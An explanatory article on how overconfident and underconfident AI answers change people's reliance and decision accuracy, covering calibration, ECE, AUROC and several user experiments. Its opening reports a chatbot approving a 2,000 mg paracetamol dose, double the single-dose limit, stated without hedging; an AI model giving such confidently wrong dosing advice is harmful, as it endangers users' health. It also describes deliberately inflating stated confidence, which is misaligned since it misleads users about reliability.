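# How Overconfident and Underconfident AI Answers Affect the People Who Use Them

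## What it means for an AI to sound too sure or not sure enough

AI systems often signal how certain an answer is, using a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", or a phrase like "I'm fairly sure". People use these signals to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or ignore it. An AI sounds too sure when its answers are right less often than the signals suggest, and not sure enough when they are right more often. To study how each mismatch affects people, researchers create it on purpose and record what users do with the answers.

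Answers about drug doses can do harm by sounding either too sure or not sure enough. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, handled a real Reddit question about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). The model approved 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. That stays within the daily limit of 4,000 mg, the only limit the answer took into account, but each dose is double the 1,000 mg allowed at one time. Such an approval sounds sure even as a bare "yes", because people take a plain statement with no qualifying words as a confident one (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

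The opposite error is to sound not sure enough. Suppose an adult with a headache took one 500 mg paracetamol tablet six hours ago, has taken nothing else that day, and asks a chatbot whether two more are all right. They normally are. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* gives a dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. The chatbot replies that two tablets might be fine, but that it can't be certain, that doses vary and that it could be mistaken. The user ignores the reply and puts up with the headache, so the correct answer doesn't help.

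"It depends" is sometimes the correct answer, and an AI can give it with full confidence. Kousar and colleagues include a question from someone who wants another 500 mg because the first 500 mg didn't work well enough, but who doesn't say when they took the first dose. Nobody could settle that from the question alone, so "It depends when you took the first one" is correct.

### Stated confidence, calibration and discrimination

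*Stated confidence* is the certainty that an AI's answer expresses to the user, whether as a number, a label or a phrase. A *hedge* is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "I'm not sure, but". Stated confidence is different from the probabilities that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) assigns to each piece of text it produces, which users normally don't see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model may have accurate internal probabilities and misleading words, or the reverse.

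*Calibration* is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated AI gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. An AI is *overconfident* if its average stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, and *underconfident* if it is lower. Calibration has to be measured over many answers and can't be judged from a single one.

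The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (often ten bins, each ten points wide), take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average stated confidence within that bin. Suppose an AI gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with 55% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.10 in the upper bin and zero in the lower, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, where zero is a perfect score. The formula ignores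 the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.06 alone doesn't show whether an AI is overconfident or underconfident.

*Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is on average. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots, for every possible confidence cutoff, the share of right answers above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area more intuitively, as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. At 1, every right answer ranks above every wrong one. At 0.5, confidence is no better than a coin flip at telling them apart, and below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence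 than right ones.

The two properties are easy to run together, so it helps to compare some invented AIs. Each gives 100 answers, 70 of them right.

| How the AI states its confidence | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% on every answer | 80% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 70% | 0 | 0.74 |
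| 79% on every right answer, 49% on every wrong one | 70% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 61% on every right answer, 91% on every wrong one | 70% | 0.55 | 0 |

An AI that states 70% confidence in every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. For the same reason, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reading ECE, which measures calibration, alongside AUROC, which measures discrimination.

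The AI that gives 79% confidence to right answers and 49% to wrong ones, by contrast, has a poor ECE, because its answers at 79% are always right and its answers at 49% are always wrong. Yet a user who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake. Unlike ECE, the Brier score reflects this advantage. It averages the squared gap between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. This AI scores 0.10, while the one that gives 70% confidence to every answer scores 0.21.

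### Wrong on average, or wrong answer by answer

Experiments on misstated confidence create two different things, and much of the apparent conflict between them starts here.

An AI can sound too sure or not sure enough because its average confidence is too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an AI that was right on 70% of its answers and gave it an average stated confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Adding ten points to the confidence of every answer makes a calibrated AI overconfident but doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. If the extra confidence makes people more willing to accept answers, they will accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

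The other is a mismatch on individual answers, where the AI has high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. The last AI in the table does this every time. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so anyone who checked only the averages would miss the problem, but a user who relied on its confidence to decide which answers to trust would do worse than one who ignored it.

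Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, lay out the possibilities for a single answer as a two-by-two table:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High stated confidence** | Confident correct answer: the user has good reason to accept it | *Confidently wrong answer*: the user may accept something false |
| **Low stated confidence** | *Hesitant correct answer*: the user may reject it, or spend time finding the answer again | Hesitant wrong answer: the user has a warning and can check |

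An AI can give a confidently wrong answer without being overconfident. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each and 10 are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but the people who received those 10 still got a confidently wrong answer. Better calibration makes such errors rarer among confident answers but can't eliminate them.

Dhuliawala and colleagues apply the word "calibrated" to single answers. They call an answer "calibrated" if it is confident and correct or hesitant and wrong, and "miscalibrated" if it is confident and wrong or hesitant and correct. Their ordinary, "calibrated" stream of answers is right 70% of the time, with confidence drawn evenly from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Average confidence is therefore about 57%, so the stream is underconfident in the sense used here, even though its confidence levels separate right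 answers from wrong ones well. This is not a flaw in the experiment, but a reader who takes "calibrated" to mean that average confidence equals accuracy will misread what the comparison group saw.

### Measuring what users do

*Overreliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Some papers call them misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still follow it to save time.

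*Joint accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right after the person has seen the AI's answer. It measures what people ultimately care about, but it can hide whether they relied on the AI too much or too little. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 70% of the time has a joint accuracy of 70%, with no underreliance and the most overreliance possible.

To measure any of this, researchers need to know what the person would have done without the AI. Most therefore use an *answer-advice-answer design*, which psychologists know from research on human advice as the judge-advisor framework:

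1. The participant answers a question alone.
2. The AI's answer appears, usually with its stated confidence.
3. The participant gives a final answer, either keeping the original or changing it.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, participants first decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's choice with a percentage, then decided again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and in 20 of them, people answered first.

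The initial answer matters because agreement isn't reliance. If a participant picks Chicago, the AI also picks Chicago and the final answer is Chicago, the AI may have had no influence at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into its definition, which counts only the cases where the two differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr\bigl[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\bigr]$$

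*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines reliance as the probability that a person's final decision matches the AI's answer when that answer differs from the person's own first answer. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right is underreliance. Keeping a right answer or switching to one is correct.

Other researchers count a case as overreliance whenever the AI's wrong answer becomes the final decision, even if the person had already chosen that answer alone. This choice can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose an AI is wrong on 30 yes-or-no questions. The participant had already given the same wrong answer on 10 of them, and keeps it. On the other 20, the participant was right at first but switches to the AI's answer on 5. Counting all wrong final answers gives an overreliance rate of 15 in 30, or 50%. Counting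 only switches away from a right answer gives 5 in 20, or 25%. Rates from different papers are comparable only if they are based on the same counting method.

The design also differs from how people normally use chatbots. People rarely write down their own answer before they open one, and Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a real conversation, with its follow-up questions and revisions, has no single moment when the person accepts or rejects the advice. The design works much better for questions with one correct answer than for open-ended advice.

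### Why researchers script the AI

A real chatbot's confidence varies with the difficulty of the question, so counting how often people accept its confident and hesitant answers would not show the effect of confidence alone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which an AI has to pick out the piece that a person describes. When it asked three models separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the uncertainty rose as the descriptions grew vaguer. The error rate also rose, from 0% for the most detailed descriptions to 77% for the vague ones.

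If users reject more of the hesitant answers, the hesitant wording may have put them off. But those answers also went with harder questions, where the answer itself may have looked weak and the users' own knowledge was probably different. Data from a real model can't easily separate these explanations.

To separate the effect of an AI's confidence from that of its accuracy, researchers script its answers and confidence in advance, randomly assign participants to groups, and vary only the confidence displayed. Li and colleagues preset every answer and percentage, and kept the AI's accuracy at 70% in all groups. Dhuliawala and colleagues generated confidence values between 70% and 100% for confidently wrong answers and between 10% and 40% for hesitant correct ones. They also made up questions with fictional premises so that participants could neither know the answers nor look them up. Poelitz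 and colleagues instead used moves that a real model had made in recorded games, and changed only the accompanying message or what participants could see of the board.

This control makes the results harder to apply to real use. A participant who faces a made-up question has little except the stated confidence to go on, so it probably influences them more than it would a pharmacist reading a dose. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 7 of which used a simulated AI and 20 of which relied on novices such as crowd workers. They caution that such set-ups may not reproduce how people behave with real systems. A scripted experiment can establish that a change in stated confidence caused a change in decisions, but it can't measure how often real chatbots are confidently wrong, because the researchers set that rate themselves.

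## How misstated confidence changes joint accuracy in theory

Misstated confidence can lower joint accuracy, leave it alone or even raise it. An invented example shows how.

A user and an AI answer the same 100 questions. The AI is right on 85% of the 60 easy questions (51 answers) and 47.5% of the 40 hard ones (19 answers), or 70% overall. The user is right 65% of the time on both sets and can't tell the sets apart. After seeing the AI's answer, the user follows it if its stated confidence exceeds 65% and otherwise keeps their own. This rule is sensible for someone who is right 65% of the time and takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. The 65% threshold is the user's *cutoff*, and the assumption that people decide this way is the cutoff model.

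If the AI states its true accuracy on each set, the user follows it on the easy questions (51 right) and answers the hard ones alone (26 right). Joint accuracy is 77%, better than either could manage alone. Other figures, or another cutoff, give other results:

| Stated on the easy 60 | Stated on the hard 40 | Average stated confidence | User's cutoff | User follows the AI on | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
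| 85% | 47.5% | 70% | 65% | the easy 60 | 77 |
| 95% | 70% | 85% | 65% | all 100 | 70 |
| 60% | 30% | 48% | 65% | none | 65 |
| 95% | 60% | 81% | 65% | the easy 60 | 77 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 65% | all 100 | 70 |
| 85% | 47.5% | 70% | 90% | none | 65 |
| 95% | 47.5% | 76% | 90% | the easy 60 | 77 |

An AI that states 95% confidence on easy questions and 70% on hard ones is overconfident. The user follows it on the hard questions too, and gets 19 of them right instead of 26. If the user and the AI make mistakes independently, the user swaps about 14 right answers for wrong ones, which is overreliance, and about 7 wrong answers for right ones. If the AI instead states 60% and 30%, the user never follows it, and gets 39 of the easy questions right instead of 51. Underconfidence reduces accuracy more in this example, but with more hard questions, overconfidence would reduce it more.

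The AI that states 95% and 60% is almost as overconfident on average as the one that states 95% and 70%, but it does no harm because both figures stay on the same side of the user's 65% cutoff as the honest ones. Misstated confidence matters when it moves answers across that cutoff. This AI could overstate its confidence in hard answers by 17.5 points, or understate its confidence in easy ones by nearly 20, before the user would act differently.

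Real users have different cutoffs, so a shift in the AI's stated confidence will usually change whether some of them follow it. Suppose every user is right 65% of the time but their cutoffs vary, and the AI overstates its confidence by ten points, giving 95% instead of 85% on easy questions and 57.5% instead of 47.5% on hard ones. Users with cutoffs between 47.5% and 57.5% start following it on the hard questions and each lose 7 right answers. Users with cutoffs between 85% and 95% start following it on the easy questions and each gain 12. Depending on how many users are in each group, an experiment with this AI could find harm, benefit or no overall effect.

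An AI's discrimination affects its user's accuracy separately from its calibration. The AI that states 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate, and its user gets only 70 right. The AI that states 95% and 60% has an expected calibration error of 0.11, yet its user gets 77 right.

The confidence an AI should state also depends on the user's bias. Someone who follows the AI only when it states at least 90% confidence, perhaps because they overrate themselves or distrust machines, ignores an honest 85% and gets 65 questions right. If the AI states 95% on the easy questions instead, the user's score returns to 77. People who under-respond to AI advice are in this position, and some researchers have optimised an AI's stated confidence, inflating it to compensate. But a user who noticed that answers given at 95% were right only 85% of the time would go back to ignoring them.

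### When discrimination is worth more than accuracy

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turn the cutoff into a general formula. They call the cutoff a "switch-point" and discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". In their model the AI has accuracy $\theta$. Its confidence in right answers and its confidence in wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width (on a log-odds scale), and $d$ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The AUROC follows directly from it, as $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The user is right with probability $c_h$ on every question, knows this, and accepts the AI's answer whenever it is at least as likely to be right as their own. Joint accuracy is then

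$$c_h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\text{logit}(c_h)-\text{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

Here $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the cutoff, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term counts the questions the user answers alone and gets right. The second counts the right answers the user accepts from the AI.

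For a user who is right 65% of the time, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 76% with an AI that is 70% accurate and has $d = 1$ (an AUROC of 0.76). With an AI that is only 60% accurate but has $d = 2$ (an AUROC of 0.92), joint accuracy is 79%. The second AI is the better partner even though it is less accurate than the user, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion. This can't happen when the user is close to guessing, because such a user should always defer to the AI, and joint accuracy then depends only on the AI's accuracy.

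The formula doesn't include the AI's average stated confidence. If the AI inflates every answer by the same amount on the log-odds scale, both curves and the cutoff move together, and $d$ stays the same. The formula assumes a user who knows how often each stated figure turns out to be right, whereas the user in the 100-question example takes the figures at face value. If the AI stated 95% and 70%, the informed user would know that "70%" means 47.5% and would still get 77 right. So uniform overconfidence hurts people only to the extent that they haven't worked out what the figures mean. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that real people aren't ideal users, and treat their results as an upper bound.

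They also tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and then learned the truth, 100 times over. Each had one of five AIs:

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Accuracy before advice | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
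| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Better discrimination alone raised joint accuracy by 11 percentage points. The AI that was right 55% of the time, no better than the participants, helped them more than each of three AIs that were right 66% of the time. Participants could still have done better. With the 66% AI whose AUROC was 0.99, someone who accepted all its right answers and used their own answers for the rest would have reached roughly 84%. Each AI had only 21 to 23 users, and the feedback after every answer gave them an unusually good chance to learn what its confidence meant.

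The same two researchers, Li and Steyvers, had tested the formula without live users in an earlier paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025). They paired people's recorded labels for distorted photographs with the outputs of 20 image classifiers, making 4,000 pairs. A rule then picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given how accurate the person and the classifier each usually were at that level of confidence. Predicted and simulated joint accuracy correlated at 0.92, but an increase in the AI's discrimination raised simulated accuracy only about half as much as the formula implied.

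Discrimination is also harder to fix than calibration. A developer can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the confidence figures, but rescaling leaves their order unchanged. Discrimination tends to rise with accuracy, but not always. Across 102 variants of older open language models on a reading test, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and discrimination, though a few Llama variants were inaccurate but good at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

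### Why calibration may not be enough

Suppose the AI discriminates reasonably well and is perfectly calibrated. It may still be impossible for a sensible user to make the best decisions with it, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove for yes-or-no decisions. By a sensible user they mean one whose willingness to say yes never falls when the AI's confidence, or their own, goes up. (Confidence here means the probability of a yes, so 10% is a confident no.)

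The trouble comes from what the user knows and the AI doesn't. Imagine a doctor deciding which of 200 patients to test for a disease, where a test is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 30%. The numbers are invented:

| | AI states 40% | AI states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks disease unlikely | 18 of 50 ill (36%) | 4 of 20 ill (20%) |
| Doctor thinks disease likely | 22 of 50 ill (44%) | 56 of 80 ill (70%) |
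| All patients | 40 of 100 ill | 60 of 100 ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, yet among the patients the doctor doubts are ill, those given 60% are less likely to be ill than those given 40%. This could happen if the AI's 60% usually comes from a shadow on a scan, and the doctor doubts exactly those patients whose shadow is an old scar. The best policy is to test everyone except the 20 doubted patients at 60% (top right). A doctor who trusts higher figures more can't follow this policy, because if they test the doubted patients at 40%, they will also test those at 60%. If they skip both groups, they miss 22 people who are ill, including 18 in the 40% group, which is worth testing.

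*Human-alignment* is the property that rules this out. If $h$ is the user's own confidence and $b$ the AI's, perfect alignment requires that

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

Alignment requires that if both parties are at least as confident of a yes in one case as in another, a yes is at least as likely in that case. The doctor's table violates this condition by 16 points (36% against 20%). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment some sensible policy is the best one, and that if violations are no bigger than $\alpha$, the loss from using a sensible policy is at most proportional to $\alpha$.

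To achieve this, they calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would display 36% or 20% when the doctor is doubtful and 44% or 70% when the doctor isn't. But the AI must have the user's confidence level before it displays a figure.

Alignment also justifies the cutoff model. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that under perfect alignment the best policy is a cutoff on the AI's confidence, with one cutoff for each level of the user's own confidence. This makes the policy easier to learn from experience. If a user has four levels of self-confidence and the AI uses 100 different percentages, alignment means the user needs to learn only four cutoffs instead of learning about 400 combinations.

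The evidence that alignment helps people in practice is weaker than the theoretical case for it. In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks. People with the AI did better than people alone on every task, but they beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task with by far the fewest alignment violations after allowing for sampling noise. The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the two researchers urge caution.

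In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed up with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability that it was red, and could then revise their guess. To vary alignment, the researchers biased which cards participants saw. When people's first guess wasn't the best one available, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But those groups had also seen different cards, so their information differed too. A cleaner comparison kept the bias in the cards and changed only the AI's probabilities, recalibrating them to participants' own confidence, and the gain was about 2 points.

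### Do people use a cutoff?

The cutoff model assumes that people know roughly how good they are, read the AI's confidence correctly and compare the two. In some conditions they come close to doing this. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from an AI that was worse than people at the task, about as good, or better. The AI showed its confidence in shades of green. With all three AIs, participants' accuracy came close to a demanding standard, the share of images that either the person or the AI could get right alone. The researchers suggest that people know how well they recognise everyday objects, that rating their own confidence made them deliberate, and that feedback after every image taught them what the AI could do.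 Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has none of these advantages.

In a follow-up study, *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify the same kind of images alone and then again with the AI's advice. Some saw the AI's confidence, and others saw only its top choice.

| AI's accuracy compared with people's | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of switching answers |
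|---|---|---|
| Worse | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Similar | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| Better | 14% higher | 30% lower |

People were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own first answer, as expected if their cutoff for switching rises with self-confidence. But showing the AI's confidence made people switch more often with the least accurate AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration was the reason. That AI also had the largest calibration error, so its stated confidence may have exceeded people's cutoffs even when its answers were wrong. Their design can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. The confidence display also showed the AI's other candidate categories, so the groups differed in more than whether they saw its confidence.

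The cutoff can also be wrong. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In their first study, of 94 people, those whose self-confidence was worse calibrated showed more underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34). In another study, of 117 people, the researchers trained one group with feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. All participants then worked with a calibrated AI that was right 75% of the time. When they disagreed with it, the trained group more often sided with whichever party was more confident. They were also more accurate and showed less underreliance, but their overreliance did not change significantly.

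Some of that improvement probably had nothing to do with the AI. The training also improved people's first answers, and Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as underreliance when the AI was right, even if a better first answer would have prevented the error. On the questions where person and AI initially disagreed, the trained group was not significantly more accurate.

Their most telling result for the cutoff model is that the trained group made more errors than the untrained group when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitant but correct. Comparing one's own confidence with the AI's is rational when the AI is calibrated, but it leaves people more exposed to error when the AI's confidence in a particular answer is misleading.

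If users accept an AI's answer only when its confidence is above a cutoff, overconfident users will tend to set the cutoff too high and reject answers they should have accepted, while underconfident users will tend to set it too low and make the opposite mistake. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern among 732 people who judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21. More confident participants lost out relatively more when the AI was right, and less confident participants did when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen images on which the AI was well calibrated, and told participants that it was calibrated and better than the average person.

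Access to the AI raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, being one standard deviation better calibrated about themselves added another 1.4 points. People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most, nearly 10 points. Caplin and colleagues assigned the AI at random but couldn't assign self-knowledge, so people with good self-knowledge may differ in other ways. The result still held when the researchers accounted for scores on a reasoning test.

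Nearly 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. Of those who had the AI's help, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its answers. In the 100-question example, raising the user's cutoff from 65% to about 76% would not lower accuracy, because the AI states only two confidence levels and neither lies in between. An AI whose confidence takes many values will have some answers in that gap, and an overconfident user will wrongly reject them.

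Finally, the user's cutoff may change. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the confidence the AI states, so an overconfident AI can raise the user's cutoff. This could even improve joint accuracy. If an AI that states 95% and 70% pulled the example user's cutoff from 65% to 75%, the user would stop following it on the hard questions and joint accuracy would recover from 70% to 77%. In the study, however, the drift weakened the match between self-confidence and accuracy for most participants, usually by pushing self-confidence further above accuracy. When the AI acted as their adviser, participants with worse calibration took its correct answers less often and made more mistakes.

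## Experiments that assign people to an overconfident or underconfident AI

In theory, whether an AI whose average confidence is too high or too low hurts its users depends on their cutoffs and on whether they work out what its confidence figures mean. Researchers can test this directly by giving people AIs that answer equally well but state different average confidence. Li and colleagues ran two such experiments, with 126 people in each.

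### Ten points too low or ten points too high

Participants named the city in each photograph before and after seeing the AI's choice and its confidence percentage. They completed 10 practice photographs, filled in a questionnaire about the AI, and then completed the 30 photographs that counted. In the first experiment, they never learned whether an answer was right.

The AI was right on 70% of the photographs: 7 of the 10 practice ones and 21 of the 30 main ones. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third, and could be up to 15 points above or below that average on any single photograph. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so the AI was only slightly more accurate.

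The 2024 version of the paper gives these averages for the main photographs:

| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Misuse rate | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Disuse rate | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Rise in accuracy after advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

People's accuracy rose from about 65% to roughly 77% with the calibrated AI and 72% with either the overconfident or the underconfident one, which was still slightly better than the AI's own 70%. But a ten-point error in the AI's average confidence, in either direction, removed around two fifths of the benefit.

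The adoption rate is how often people switched to the AI's answer, presumably counting only photographs on which they and the AI first disagreed. It rises with the AI's stated confidence, as the cutoff model predicts, but less steeply. Suppose the AI's confidence levels were spread evenly over their range. A user with a cutoff of 65% who took them at face value would then follow the underconfident AI a third of the time, the calibrated one two thirds of the time and the overconfident one always. The actual rates ran from 40% to 70%, less than half the predicted spread. A mixture of users with different cutoffs would produce a flatter response like this.

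### What the misuse and disuse rates count

Li and colleagues define the disuse rate as the percentage of tasks in which a participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer. It is tempting to read 83% as the share of correct advice that people rejected, but the averages fit only if the total is all 21 photographs the AI got right:

$$\text{disuse rate} = \frac{\text{photographs where the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer}}{21}$$

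The 42 people made 882 decisions in total, and 644 of 882 gives the paper's figure of 73.016%. The other groups' averages also correspond to whole numbers of decisions. So the rate includes all the photographs on which the person had already picked the right city and had nothing to switch.

Underreliance in the ordinary sense was therefore much lower. If people were initially wrong on about 35% of those 21 photographs, the same rate as for photographs in general, the AI offered each person about 7 corrections. People accepted an average of 5.7 of them from the calibrated AI and 3.5 from the underconfident AI. The share of correct advice they rejected therefore rose from roughly a quarter to roughly a half, a larger increase than the one from 73% to 83%.

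The misuse rate is "the percentage of tasks" in which a participant switched to a wrong answer from the AI, and here Li and colleagues don't give the total. It can't be the nine photographs the AI got wrong, because no whole number of switches by 42 people over nine photographs averages 28.207%. The published figures fit better if the total is the person's own switches:

$$\text{misuse rate} \approx \frac{\text{switches to a wrong AI answer}}{\text{all switches to the AI's answer}}$$

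Under that interpretation, 41% of the switches people made with the overconfident AI were mistakes. This doesn't mean that people accepted 41% of its wrong answers.

We can use the disuse rate and the rise in accuracy to work out how an average participant's 30 answers changed. Each switch to a right answer from the AI corrected a mistake. The number of corrections minus the net gain in right answers is the number of right answers that people gave up, almost always for a wrong answer from the AI.

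| Answers per person, out of 30 | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Right answers given up | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Net improvement | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

(The figures are rounded, so a column may be off by 0.1.)

On average, each user of the underconfident AI made about two fewer corrections and avoided half a mistake. Users of the overconfident AI each lost well over one right answer and made no more corrections. The lack of extra corrections is odd, because more confidence on every answer ought to make people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

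One possible reason is that people who had picked the wrong city were probably unsure and mostly accepted the correction even from the calibrated AI, so higher stated confidence could add few corrections. Those who had picked the right city were probably surer of their answer and changed it only when the AI stated higher confidence.

Another possible explanation is that the groups' confidence figures differed in more than their average. Li and colleagues don't report whether right answers had higher percentages than wrong ones, or whether each photograph's percentage differed by the same ten points between groups. If the overconfident AI happened to give some of its highest figures to wrong answers, that would have added to the damage it did.

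### What the mediation analysis adds

To find out how the mismatch lowered accuracy, Li and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits a difference between two groups into a part that runs through some measured behaviour and a part left over. Overconfidence lowered the improvement in accuracy by 4.7 points in total:

- a loss of 6.2 points through a higher misuse rate
- a gain of 2.9 points through a higher adoption rate
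- a remaining loss of 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero

Underconfidence lowered it by 5.4 points. A loss of 9.1 points came through the higher disuse rate and a gain of 3.2 points through the lower adoption rate, which together explain nearly all of the change. Li and colleagues conclude that misuse and disuse fully account for the harm.

More adoption helps in one comparison and less adoption helps in the other because the analysis estimates the effect of adoption among people with the same level of misuse or disuse. Among people with the same share of mistakes in their switches, those who switch more usually gain more, because most switches are corrections. If two people accept equally many right answers from the AI, the one who switches more must be accepting more wrong ones.

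The analysis proves less than it seems to. The improvement in accuracy is corrections minus right answers given up, and the three rates count those same events in different ways, so they should account for nearly all of it. The analysis confirms that people lost accuracy with the overconfident AI by making bad switches, and with the underconfident AI by failing to make good ones. It doesn't explain why they did so, and it isn't evidence about trust.

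### People rarely notice on their own

After the ten practice photographs, Li and colleagues explained what "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident" mean and asked each participant which described their AI. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI (29%) and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI (26%) chose correctly, which is no better than the one in three expected from guessing. Most people in both groups thought their AI was well calibrated.

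The three groups also reported similar trust in the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in its accuracy was between 5.0 and 5.2, and average trust in its confidence figures was between 4.9 and 5.1. People with the overconfident AI switched to its answers far more often than people with the underconfident AI, but they didn't report trusting it significantly more, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

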